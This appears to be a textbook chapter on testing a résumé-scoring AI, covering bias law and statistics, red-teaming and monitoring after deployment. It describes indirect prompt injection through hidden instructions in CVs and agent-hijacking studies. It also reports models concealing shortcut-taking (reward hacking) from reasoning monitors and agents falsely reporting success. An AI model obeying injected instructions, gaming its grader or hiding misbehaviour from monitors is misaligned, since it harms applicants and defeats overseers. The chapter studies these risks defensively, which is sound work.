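EU law forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification, but it sets no four-fifths threshold. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct harmful bias in their data, starting in December 2027 for recruitment systems.

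Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which European data-protection law treats as a special category that companies may process only on narrow grounds. Sex is ordinary personal data, so comparing women and men is easier. The AI Act's 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The Omnibus has been in force since July, so the company should check the final wording before it collects anything.

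### Missing data and small groups

Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and leaving them out can change the result. Suppose that in another month 200 of the 2,000 applicants do not state their sex. Of the rest, 216 of 1,080 women and 187 of 720 men pass, so the ratio is still 0.77. Of the 200, 20 pass. If those 20 were all men and the other 180 all women, the true ratio would be 0.61. If the sexes were reversed, it would be 1.03. Neither extreme is likely, but the analyst cannot exclude a ratio above 0.8 without evidence about the sex of the 200.

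A company can ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a separate form that recruiters and the model never see. It can also guess them from names and addresses, but the guesses will be wrong more often for some people than for others. Employers may have less reason to keep such records in future, because in July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by sex, race and type of job. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so the proposal would not directly remove the data this test needs.

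A system may treat women well on average, and Black and White applicants equally on average, yet reject Black women more often. If 40 of the month's applicants are women from one ethnic minority and 5 of them pass, their selection rate is 12.5 per cent. That is less than half the rate for men, but the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors. New York's rules also let auditors omit any category with less than 2 per cent of the data from a published audit. In a month of 2,000 applicants, that means any group of fewer than 40 people.

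Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands make 36 combinations, and comparing 35 of them with the remaining one at the usual 5 per cent level would produce nearly two apparent gaps by chance. The company can get more data on each group by combining several months of results, as long as the system has not changed in between. It can also use name swaps, which need no real members of the group and can produce as many pairs as the analyst wants. But name swaps measure only the response to the name, so they can't replace the count of real applicants.

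### Proxies, and passing without fair treatment

The company could remove names and pronouns before scoring, but other details also indicate sex, such as a women's football team or several years away from work. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, descriptive words affected the estimates even when names and pronouns stayed the same. To check how much the edited résumés still reveal about sex, the analyst can train a simple program to predict it from them. If the program does much better than guessing, version 3 could in principle infer it too.

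An input that acts as a proxy for group membership does not always need to be removed. Years of experience, for example, may differ between women and men but also help predict who will do the job well, while the length of a career break may differ between them and predict nothing. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about job performance, which a comparison of selection rates cannot provide.

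Finally, the company can pass the four-fifths test without treating anyone more fairly. In the first example, it needs only 250 women to pass instead of 240, which raises the ratio to just over 0.80. It could pass ten rejected women chosen at random, and at least 74 of the 84 suitable women whom version 3 turned away would still be rejected. Lowering the threshold for everyone might also raise the ratio enough. If 50 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men passed, the gap would still be 6 points but the ratio would be 0.89. An auditor who sees a ratio just above 0.8 should therefore ask for the missed-positive rates, the threshold and a list of what changed since the last test.

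## Red-teaming: trying to make the system fail

The 500 applications in the company's evaluation were ordinary résumés. As far as anyone knows, none of the applicants was trying to trick the scoring system, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone tried. Red-teaming is a planned attempt by people or programs, acting as adversaries, to make a system fail. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the US (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*).

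### Red-teaming and its neighbours

| Kind of test | What it looks for | In the hiring example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluation | How often the system succeeds on a set list of items | The company compares 500 scores with recruiters' judgements | A rate with a margin of error |
| Penetration test | Weaknesses in computer security | A specialist tries to reach the applicant database | A list of security holes |
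| Bug bounty | Any flaw the published rules allow, usually with no end date | The company pays outsiders for each valid report | Reports as they arrive |
| Red-teaming | Ways to bring about particular harms | Testers try to get an unsuitable applicant past the threshold | Examples of failure |

Real exercises often fall between these. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. In one, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, generated 50 images per prompt and labelled each person's gender by hand. This is close to an evaluation because it produces a rate. In another, the team found a known security flaw in an outdated video component,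 which an ordinary penetration test could also have found. The team also poses as users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. This goes beyond the definition above, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker does so on purpose.

Prize competitions pay for results, as bug bounties do, but have fixed scenarios and a closing date. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range is an evaluation because it measures the model's skill as an attacker.

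Labeling a result as red-teaming affects how readers interpret it. If red-teamers find 12 ways to fool version 3 of a system, the company knows that version 3 can be fooled, but not how often it will be.

### How the hiring company runs an exercise

The hiring company starts by choosing two harms to look for: an unsuitable applicant passes the threshold, or a summary reveals another applicant's personal details. Microsoft's team also starts with a possible harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it, because this is more likely to turn up findings that matter in practice. One way an applicant could cause either of the hiring company's two harms is by hiding instructions to the model in a CV, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text as one input and may act on both.

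The plan specifies the version, prompt and threshold under test and what counts as a success. Version 3's scores vary by a few points between runs, so a single pass could be luck. The testers therefore score each doctored application and a clean copy five times each. They count a success only if the doctored application passes at least four times and the clean copy passes at most once.

Four people take part: a recruiter, a security tester, an engineer who did not build the system, and an outsider. A tester who can see the score and the prompt will find weaknesses faster than one who, like a real applicant, learns only whether an interview follows. The company can give testers this fuller access to find as many faults as possible, then check which ones an applicant could have found without it. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and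 that an external team willing to recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

The testers work on a copy of the system with invented applicants and no connection to the live queue or to outgoing mail. They follow written rules on what is off limits, who can stop the exercise and what to do if real personal data turns up. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the company also needs the vendor's permission to attack it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, asked several companies for permission, got no answer and did not test those models. In exercises that deal with violence or abuse, testers need to be able to stop when the material distresses them.

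The log records the input, settings, output, time and tester for every attempt. It has to include failed attacks so that the company can calculate the success rate. The company restricts access to the log because it contains attacks that work.

Next, someone rates each finding by how much harm it does, how easily others could repeat it and whether the company could undo the damage. An average would hide these differences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, on an agent built on a 2024 model. The testers tried to make the agent do five things, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to holding the user's files to ransom. Their attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between the five. At the hiring company, a trick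 that wins someone an undeserved interview wastes an hour of a recruiter's time. Leaking a home address is more serious, even if it happens once in 500 tries, because the company cannot undo the leak.

Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams develop the fixes. The hiring company likewise gives each finding an owner and a deadline. A fix can be made outside the model. For example, Version 3 doesn't need access to one applicant's file while it scores another's, and removing that access is more reliable than training the model not to disclose the file's contents.

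### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the testers found 60 inputs, of six kinds, that made the system fail. If the engineers train version 3 on all 60 and the testers then retry them, a perfect result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those inputs. So the company gives the engineers the 40 inputs from four of the kinds and holds back the 20 from the other two. After the repair, none of the 40 causes a failure but 9 of the 20 still do, so the weakness remains.

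CAISI's tests show that an agent can look much safer than it is when testers use only existing attacks. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded against the agent 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using a random subset of the tasks, and tried them on the rest. The strongest of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

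The retest should also include honest applicants. A clumsy repair might mark down every résumé with an unusual layout, and the company would have to repeat its tests of agreement and bias to notice. (Feffer and colleagues mention research in which safety training had made a model refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.)

Even a good red-team result goes out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. They expect assurance about models to go out of date fastest, because attacks and models both change quickly. The company should therefore put an expiry date on its red-team report and repeat the exercise sooner if the model or prompt changes.

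### What no success in 300 attempts means

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get a hidden instruction past version 3, and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and none affects the others, then:

chance of 300 failures = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A system that fails on 1 per cent of attempts has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of showing no failures in 300 attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a clean result therefore lets the company rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower rates. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

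One per cent sounds small, but attackers can try more than once:

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 100 tries at 1 per cent, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The chance that at least one instruction gets through is the same if 100 of the month's 2,000 applicants each hide one once.

Rare failures are a problem for any system with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour instead of only counting the times it appears. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method helps a developer who expects many queries like those in the sample, but it is less useful against someone looking for a query unlike any of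 them.

### Why a searching attacker is different

The formulas treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers change their approach after a failure, repeat whatever works and may tell others. If one applicant finds a trick and posts it online, nearly all of next month's 100 attempts could succeed, even though the testers' limit was 1 per cent.

The testers' own attempts are not independent either. Suppose their 300 attempts were ten ideas with 30 small variations each, and the variations of an idea always succeed or fail together. The company then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26 per cent, not 1 per cent. That limit also applies only to ideas like those ten. A report that gives the number of attempts but not the number of different approaches can therefore make the testing look more thorough than it was.

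Dependence can also make repeated attempts less successful than the formula predicts. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded for each attack, so some attacks must have had a far lower chance than average.

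### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published attack success rates often don't give buyers a sound basis for choosing the safer of two models. They say the rates must measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

Studies break the first condition when they count tries differently for the methods they compare. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new method had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. But the study's researchers had scored the new method on the best of 392 responses to each request and the old one on a single response. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time.

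The second condition can fail because of the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack worked. The measured rate depends on the judge's errors:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. A buyer would wrongly conclude that one system is safer. The remedy is to check the judge's verdicts against people's separately for each system.

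The test requests can also be mislabelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities from one set of supposedly harmful requests. Answering would clearly have broken the developer's policy for only one of the ten, and clearly would not have for two.

None of this applies to a team that only wants to find out whether a failure is possible, because one confirmed example is enough to show that it is.

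### Experts, crowds and programs

Four recent studies give an idea of what different kinds of attacker achieve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked AI agents for $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to instructions hidden in outside material such as emails and web pages. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied users of a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. Feffer and colleagues (2026) used a program to carry out the attacks.

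| Study | Attackers | Targets | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 people, some using programs | 30 challenges | 214,271 | 4,214 |
| Feffer and colleagues (2026) | One language model | 5 models, 45 sets of instructions | 22,500 | About 17% of valid results |

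The rates in the first three rows are between 2 and 3.5 per cent, but the tasks, rules and judges all differed, so the targets may not be equally secure.

In the 2025 competition, participants got every model to break every policy they targeted. Attacks through outside material succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. A session can include many attempts. The higher rate is a concern for the hiring company, because its system mainly reads documents from strangers.

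Attack success rates in the 2026 competition ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most robust model failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. An attack usually counted as a success only if it also left no sign in the agent's final answer, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed it. The models date from 2025, and the attackers had unusual advantages, because they saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets one message per conversation. The rates do not measure how often such attacks happen.

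A crowd is useful partly because it contains a few very skilled attackers, who Dziemian and colleagues found had a disproportionate influence on the results. Five families of attack worked across several scenarios and models with little change, and four of the five each came from a single person. Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents competitions as a way to keep up with attackers who adapt, which a fixed list of attacks cannot do.

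Other exercises recruit members of the public for their varied backgrounds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three, including one with NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States and one in Singapore about cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A team of security specialists from one country would probably miss a stereotype that is offensive only in another.

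Mulla and colleagues make the strongest case for automation. Users who relied on programs at least some of the time solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, against 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. Only about 5 per cent of the cases involved any automation. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people chose their own methods and the more skilled may have been more likely to write programs. The researchers also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so a persistent user working by hand could be counted in the more successful group. People who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster.

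The success rate in the same data also depends heavily on whether the study counts attempts or challenges. Fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8 per cent of the challenges they took on.

Automated tools still need people to tell them what to look for. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations do red-teaming, said that human experts have to supply the first examples in a new field before automated tools can build on them. Microsoft's team uses its own automated tool to test more cases and estimate how likely a failure is, but relies on specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine, where a model's judgement is less reliable.

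None of these studies randomly assigned experts, a crowd and a program to the same targets with the same budget, so they do not show which is best. The hiring company could sensibly have its four testers think up different kinds of attack and use a program to produce and run the variations. A public competition would make more sense for the vendor, whose model many companies use.

### The charge that red-teaming is theatre

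In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer.

The scope of red-teaming is often vague. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part or how much testing is enough. Many exercises had equally broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. When time was short, some testers kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

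Testers need some freedom, because a team that looks only for harms on a list will not discover new ones, but readers still need to know what the team covered. The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues makes leaving this out look more serious. They took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, and had the same program attack five models with each version. The area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of model, at 1.31. The result comes from simulations with one main attacker and one judge, though a second attacker gave similar patterns. An exercise can't rule out harms nobody looked for, and if the result also holds for human testers, a low number of failures may partly reflect what the organisers asked for.

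The second premise is that organisations do not report enough. They published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises in the 2024 study, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one of those three. They did not give complete costs for any of the six. Publishing working attacks would help attackers, but that does not explain why companies also leave out the number of testers, the time spent or the areas they skipped. The organisers of the 2026 competition reached a reasonable compromise. They published the design and totals, gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes.

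Reporting on red-teaming is still uneven. The 2026 study reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some publications included the full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues list 13 features that a report could state without printing the instructions, such as the testers' expertise, the time limit and the definition of harm.

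The third premise is that nobody has to act on the findings. All six exercises found problems, and none led a company to withhold its model. Companies often did not say what they had repaired or whether the repair worked. Releasing a model after finding faults is not necessarily wrong, because the company may have fixed them first. Microsoft's team, for example, describes repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. But outsiders usually have to take a company's word that it fixed the faults.

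The 2023 executive order is no longer in force, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. That duty falls on the model's developer, so it would not require the hiring company to fix a scoring system that a CV can fool.

In each of the six cases Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism of red-teaming is convincing against a company that says only that it "red-teamed" a product, but much weaker against one that reports what its testers tried, what worked, what the engineers changed and how the retest went.

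*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most exercises concentrate on technical flaws in models and pay too little attention to the wider system around them. The hiring company could easily make this mistake. Its testers might spend two weeks trying to fool version 3 and never check whether a recruiter who notices a suspicious CV knows whom to tell.

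## Monitoring a system after deployment

Evaluation, bias testing and red-teaming show how version 3 behaved during the test. The system then stays in use for months while the applicants, the jobs and the vendor's software change, so the company monitors it to find out whether the earlier results still hold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. That includes continuous tracking, a yearly re-test, or a box where recruiters can report odd scores.

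### Six categories

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column gives a possible signal for each at the hiring company.

| Category | What it covers | Signal in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Agreement with recruiters on a fresh sample they judge without seeing scores |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Share of applications that wait more than an hour for a score |
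| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often recruiters reject someone the system passed |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Number of résumés with hidden text |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of applicants who received the required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects beyond the system itself | How many people every employer using the vendor's model turns away |

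The company can collect the first five signals itself, but the last would require records from other employers, who have little reason to share them.

NIST released AI 800-4 in March 2026. CAISI staff began with 23 papers, a collection that later grew to 87, and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium, respectively. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the papers and workshops by theme. AI 800-4 is therefore a good record of what practitioners found difficult about monitoring in mid-2025, but it does not test any monitoring methods.

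The practitioners lacked trusted standards for methods and tools, and had no established way to share information about failures. They wanted baselines and limits that would trigger a review. Some were unsure about more basic matters. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected these factors.

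### Changes in inputs, outputs and correct answers

Drift can occur in three places. The inputs change if, for example, more people apply for office jobs. The outputs change if the average score rises. The relation between input and correct answer changes if the same résumé now deserves a different decision. Suppose the warehouse installs automated shelving, so forklift experience no longer helps. The résumés look the same and version 3 gives them the same scores as before, but some of those scores are now wrong.

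A change in inputs can lower accuracy even if version 3 is as good as ever at judging each kind of application. Say it agrees with recruiters on 80 per cent of office applications and 90 per cent of warehouse applications:

overall agreement = (office share × 80%) + (warehouse share × 90%)

The overall figure falls from 86 per cent to 83 per cent when the share of office applications rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If the two separate rates have not changed, the company can calculate this fall as soon as the applications arrive, without waiting for any recruiter.

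It cannot check that assumption so quickly. Inputs and outputs are visible on the day, but their relation to the correct answer can be checked only once someone supplies that answer. Recruiters judge the applicants above the threshold within days. They never judge those below it unless the company gives them a sample, and job performance takes about a year to show. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

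The quick answers can also be misleading. If recruiters gradually defer more to version 3's scores, agreement in the live queue will rise while the quality of those scores stays the same or falls. The functionality signal in the table therefore uses a sample that recruiters judge without seeing the scores.

### The population stability index

Companies often summarise a change in scores with the population stability index. The analyst divides the scores into bands, records what share of applications falls into each, and later compares the new shares with the old:

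index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At launch, the hiring company sets four bands so that each holds 25 per cent of applications. Some months later the shares are 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent.

| Score band | At launch | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
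| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |

Every band whose share grew or shrank adds to the total. By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The company's index of 0.105 is just above the lower threshold.

The 0.1 threshold does not follow from the formula. If the analyst had used two bands instead of four for the same applicants and scores, the shares would have gone from 50 and 50 per cent to 35 and 65. The index would have been 0.093, too low to set off the alarm.

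The customary level also takes no account of how many applications there are. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly:

(number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ old applications + 1 ÷ new applications)

With four bands and 2,000 applications in each period, this is 0.003, so even an index of 0.03 would be a real change. For a small branch with 60 applications in each period, it is 0.1, and chance alone would set off the alarm in roughly four periods out of ten. It is better to choose a level based on the consequences of a shift. In the example, 200 more applications a month fall into the highest band. That band starts just below the threshold, so most of them go to recruiters, who may not have time to read them properly.

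The company cannot tell from the alarm which way the scores moved, because the index would still be 0.105 if the two columns of shares changed places. It also cannot tell why they moved. A competitor may have closed and its experienced staff applied, in which case the higher scores are correct. Alternatively, applicants may have started using the same writing tool, or the vendor may have changed the model. The index also stays at zero if the correct answers change and the scores do not, as with the forklift drivers. After an alarm, somebody has to read applications from the bands that changed most, and if they find a fault, the company begins incident response.

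### Looking for rare failures

Some failures are too rare to move an index. Suppose the résumé converter scrambles one application in a thousand, which affects about two people a month. A recruiter reviews 100 randomly chosen applications every month. The chance that at least one of them is scrambled is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The company would need about 3,000 reviews for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. At 100 a month, that would take two and a half years, and by then the fault would have affected about 60 people. The calculation assumes that the recruiter recognises every scrambled file. If half of them look like badly written résumés, the company would need twice as many reviews.

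Targeted sampling raises the odds of finding a failure by choosing cases that are more likely to have gone wrong. The company might pick files that triggered a converter warning, scores that differ between runs, or applicants who complained. Suppose 100 of the month's 2,000 files are scans, and they include 80 per cent of the scrambled applications. The failure rate in scans is then 1.6 per cent, so reviewing 100 scans gives about an 80 per cent chance of finding a failure in a single month, for the same amount of work.

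The result is biased, however. An analyst who reported a failure rate of 1.6 per cent for the whole system would overstate it by a factor of 16. The reviewers would also miss the other fifth of the failures, in ordinary files, and any failure nobody thought to look for. Participants in the CAISI workshops worried about this "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

The company could compromise by reviewing 70 of the 100 scans and 30 of the other 1,900 applications, chosen at random within each group. To estimate the total number of failures, the analyst counts each one according to how many applications it represents:

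estimated failures = (failures among reviewed scans × 100 ÷ 70) + (failures among the other reviewed files × 1,900 ÷ 30)

This removes the bias on average, but one month's estimate is very unreliable because a single failure among the 30 ordinary files counts as 63 failures. The random reviews are still worth doing because they may turn up a kind of failure the company did not expect.

### Declines in quality that users noticed first

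In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the model. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

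Anthropic was running benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups at the time. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and when they increased sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared.

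Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A program can easily detect this, and Anthropic has added a test for it. The company also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a separate copy would not reveal a fault in how live requests reach the servers.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes were responsible:

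- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make Claude Code faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

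Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of internal tests, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop. By 14 April the complaints had reached the press (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic reversed the last of the three changes on 20 April.

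Anthropic says user reports helped it identify the faults in both cases. The cases show that a fixed set of tests can give normal results while many users get worse service. Two published cases are not evidence that monitoring usually fails, because a company has more reason to publish an account of a decline its customers have already noticed than of one it caught within an hour.

The hiring company cannot count on the same kind of warning. A programmer who uses Claude Code every day can tell that today's answers are worse than last week's, whereas a rejected applicant sees one decision and no score. Recruiters could notice a run of weak candidates, but they do not see the good ones whom version 3 rejected. The company therefore needs blind samples more than a business does when its customers can judge the product themselves.

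### Programs and models that read the logs

People cannot read everything a busy AI system writes, so many companies use a program to search the logs first. The simplest programs look for particular words. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a 2026 guide, describes an investigation into why a model had done unexpectedly badly in a test of hacking skills. The researchers searched its transcripts for words typical of refusals, but when they checked the results by hand, they found that some transcripts contained clear refusals without any of the obvious words.

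A language model can pick up such cases because it takes the context into account. In 2025 OpenAI found that GPT-4o could effectively flag misbehaviour in the written reasoning of a more advanced model during training. OpenAI later used a monitor of this kind on its own staff's coding agents. Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

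The monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, and some they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With 20 reports, a monitor that misses up to about 14 per cent of such cases could still have caught them all by luck. Employees also report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor may have missed subtler cases.

Small statistical models can help choose cases for human review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes one that uses the words in an agent's transcript to detect when the agent has reported success but failed. On simulated customer-service tasks, it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 83 per cent of the time. It chose cases for review better than the best language model in the comparison, and took about 1 millisecond per transcript instead of 4 seconds. Neither was precise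 enough to use without a person checking the results.

A monitor can seem more useful than it is if it simply raises a lot of alarms. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared nowhere in the data the agent had retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 33.5 per cent of tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. But withholding the same share of answers at random would also have reduced the errors:

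55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

Only about 4 of the 23 points came from the monitor's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The hiring company can make the same comparison. If recruiters find faults in 6 per cent of the applications the monitor flags and 5 per cent of a random sample, the monitor is hardly worth having.

### When written reasoning hides the problem

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch only what the model writes there. This can go wrong, as it did when a training error at Google accidentally extended a penalty for taking shortcuts (tricks that earn a good grade without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

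During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and a monitor that relied on such mentions would have missed all of these.

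In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. The run was small and wasn't used for any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that strong pressure on written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

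The hiring company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose version 3 writes a few lines of reasoning before each score, and a monitor flags remarks that count a career break against the applicant. If engineers train the model until those remarks disappear, the monitor will have nothing to flag, but the scores may be just as low. To check, the analyst can remove the break from a sample of résumés and see whether the scores rise. The company should also keep some monitors out of training, so that it still has a measure the model has not learned to satisfy.

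### Privacy, cost and too many alarms

Monitoring collects information about people who may not expect anyone to read it. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. Removing names only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

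The hiring company could keep scores, file types and error codes for all applicants, and full texts only for the monthly review sample, with a fixed deletion date. The data kept for all applicants is enough to calculate the stability index, but not to explain a fault the company discovers after deleting the texts, so the company has to decide how far back it wants to be able to investigate.

People's time is usually the largest cost. At five minutes each, the 3,000 reviews in the earlier example would take 250 hours. A language model that took 4 seconds per application could check all 2,000 each month in a little over two hours of computing. Even so, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. The hiring company could sensibly have programs check every case and people check a sample,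 including some cases that the programs passed.

More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of scrambled résumés and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound ones. In a typical month it would flag about 40 sound applications and fewer than two scrambled ones, so only one alarm in 23 would be real. Staff who find nothing wrong in 22 of every 23 alarms may stop looking carefully. Tracking many measures at once also adds false alarms, just as comparing many groups does in bias testing.

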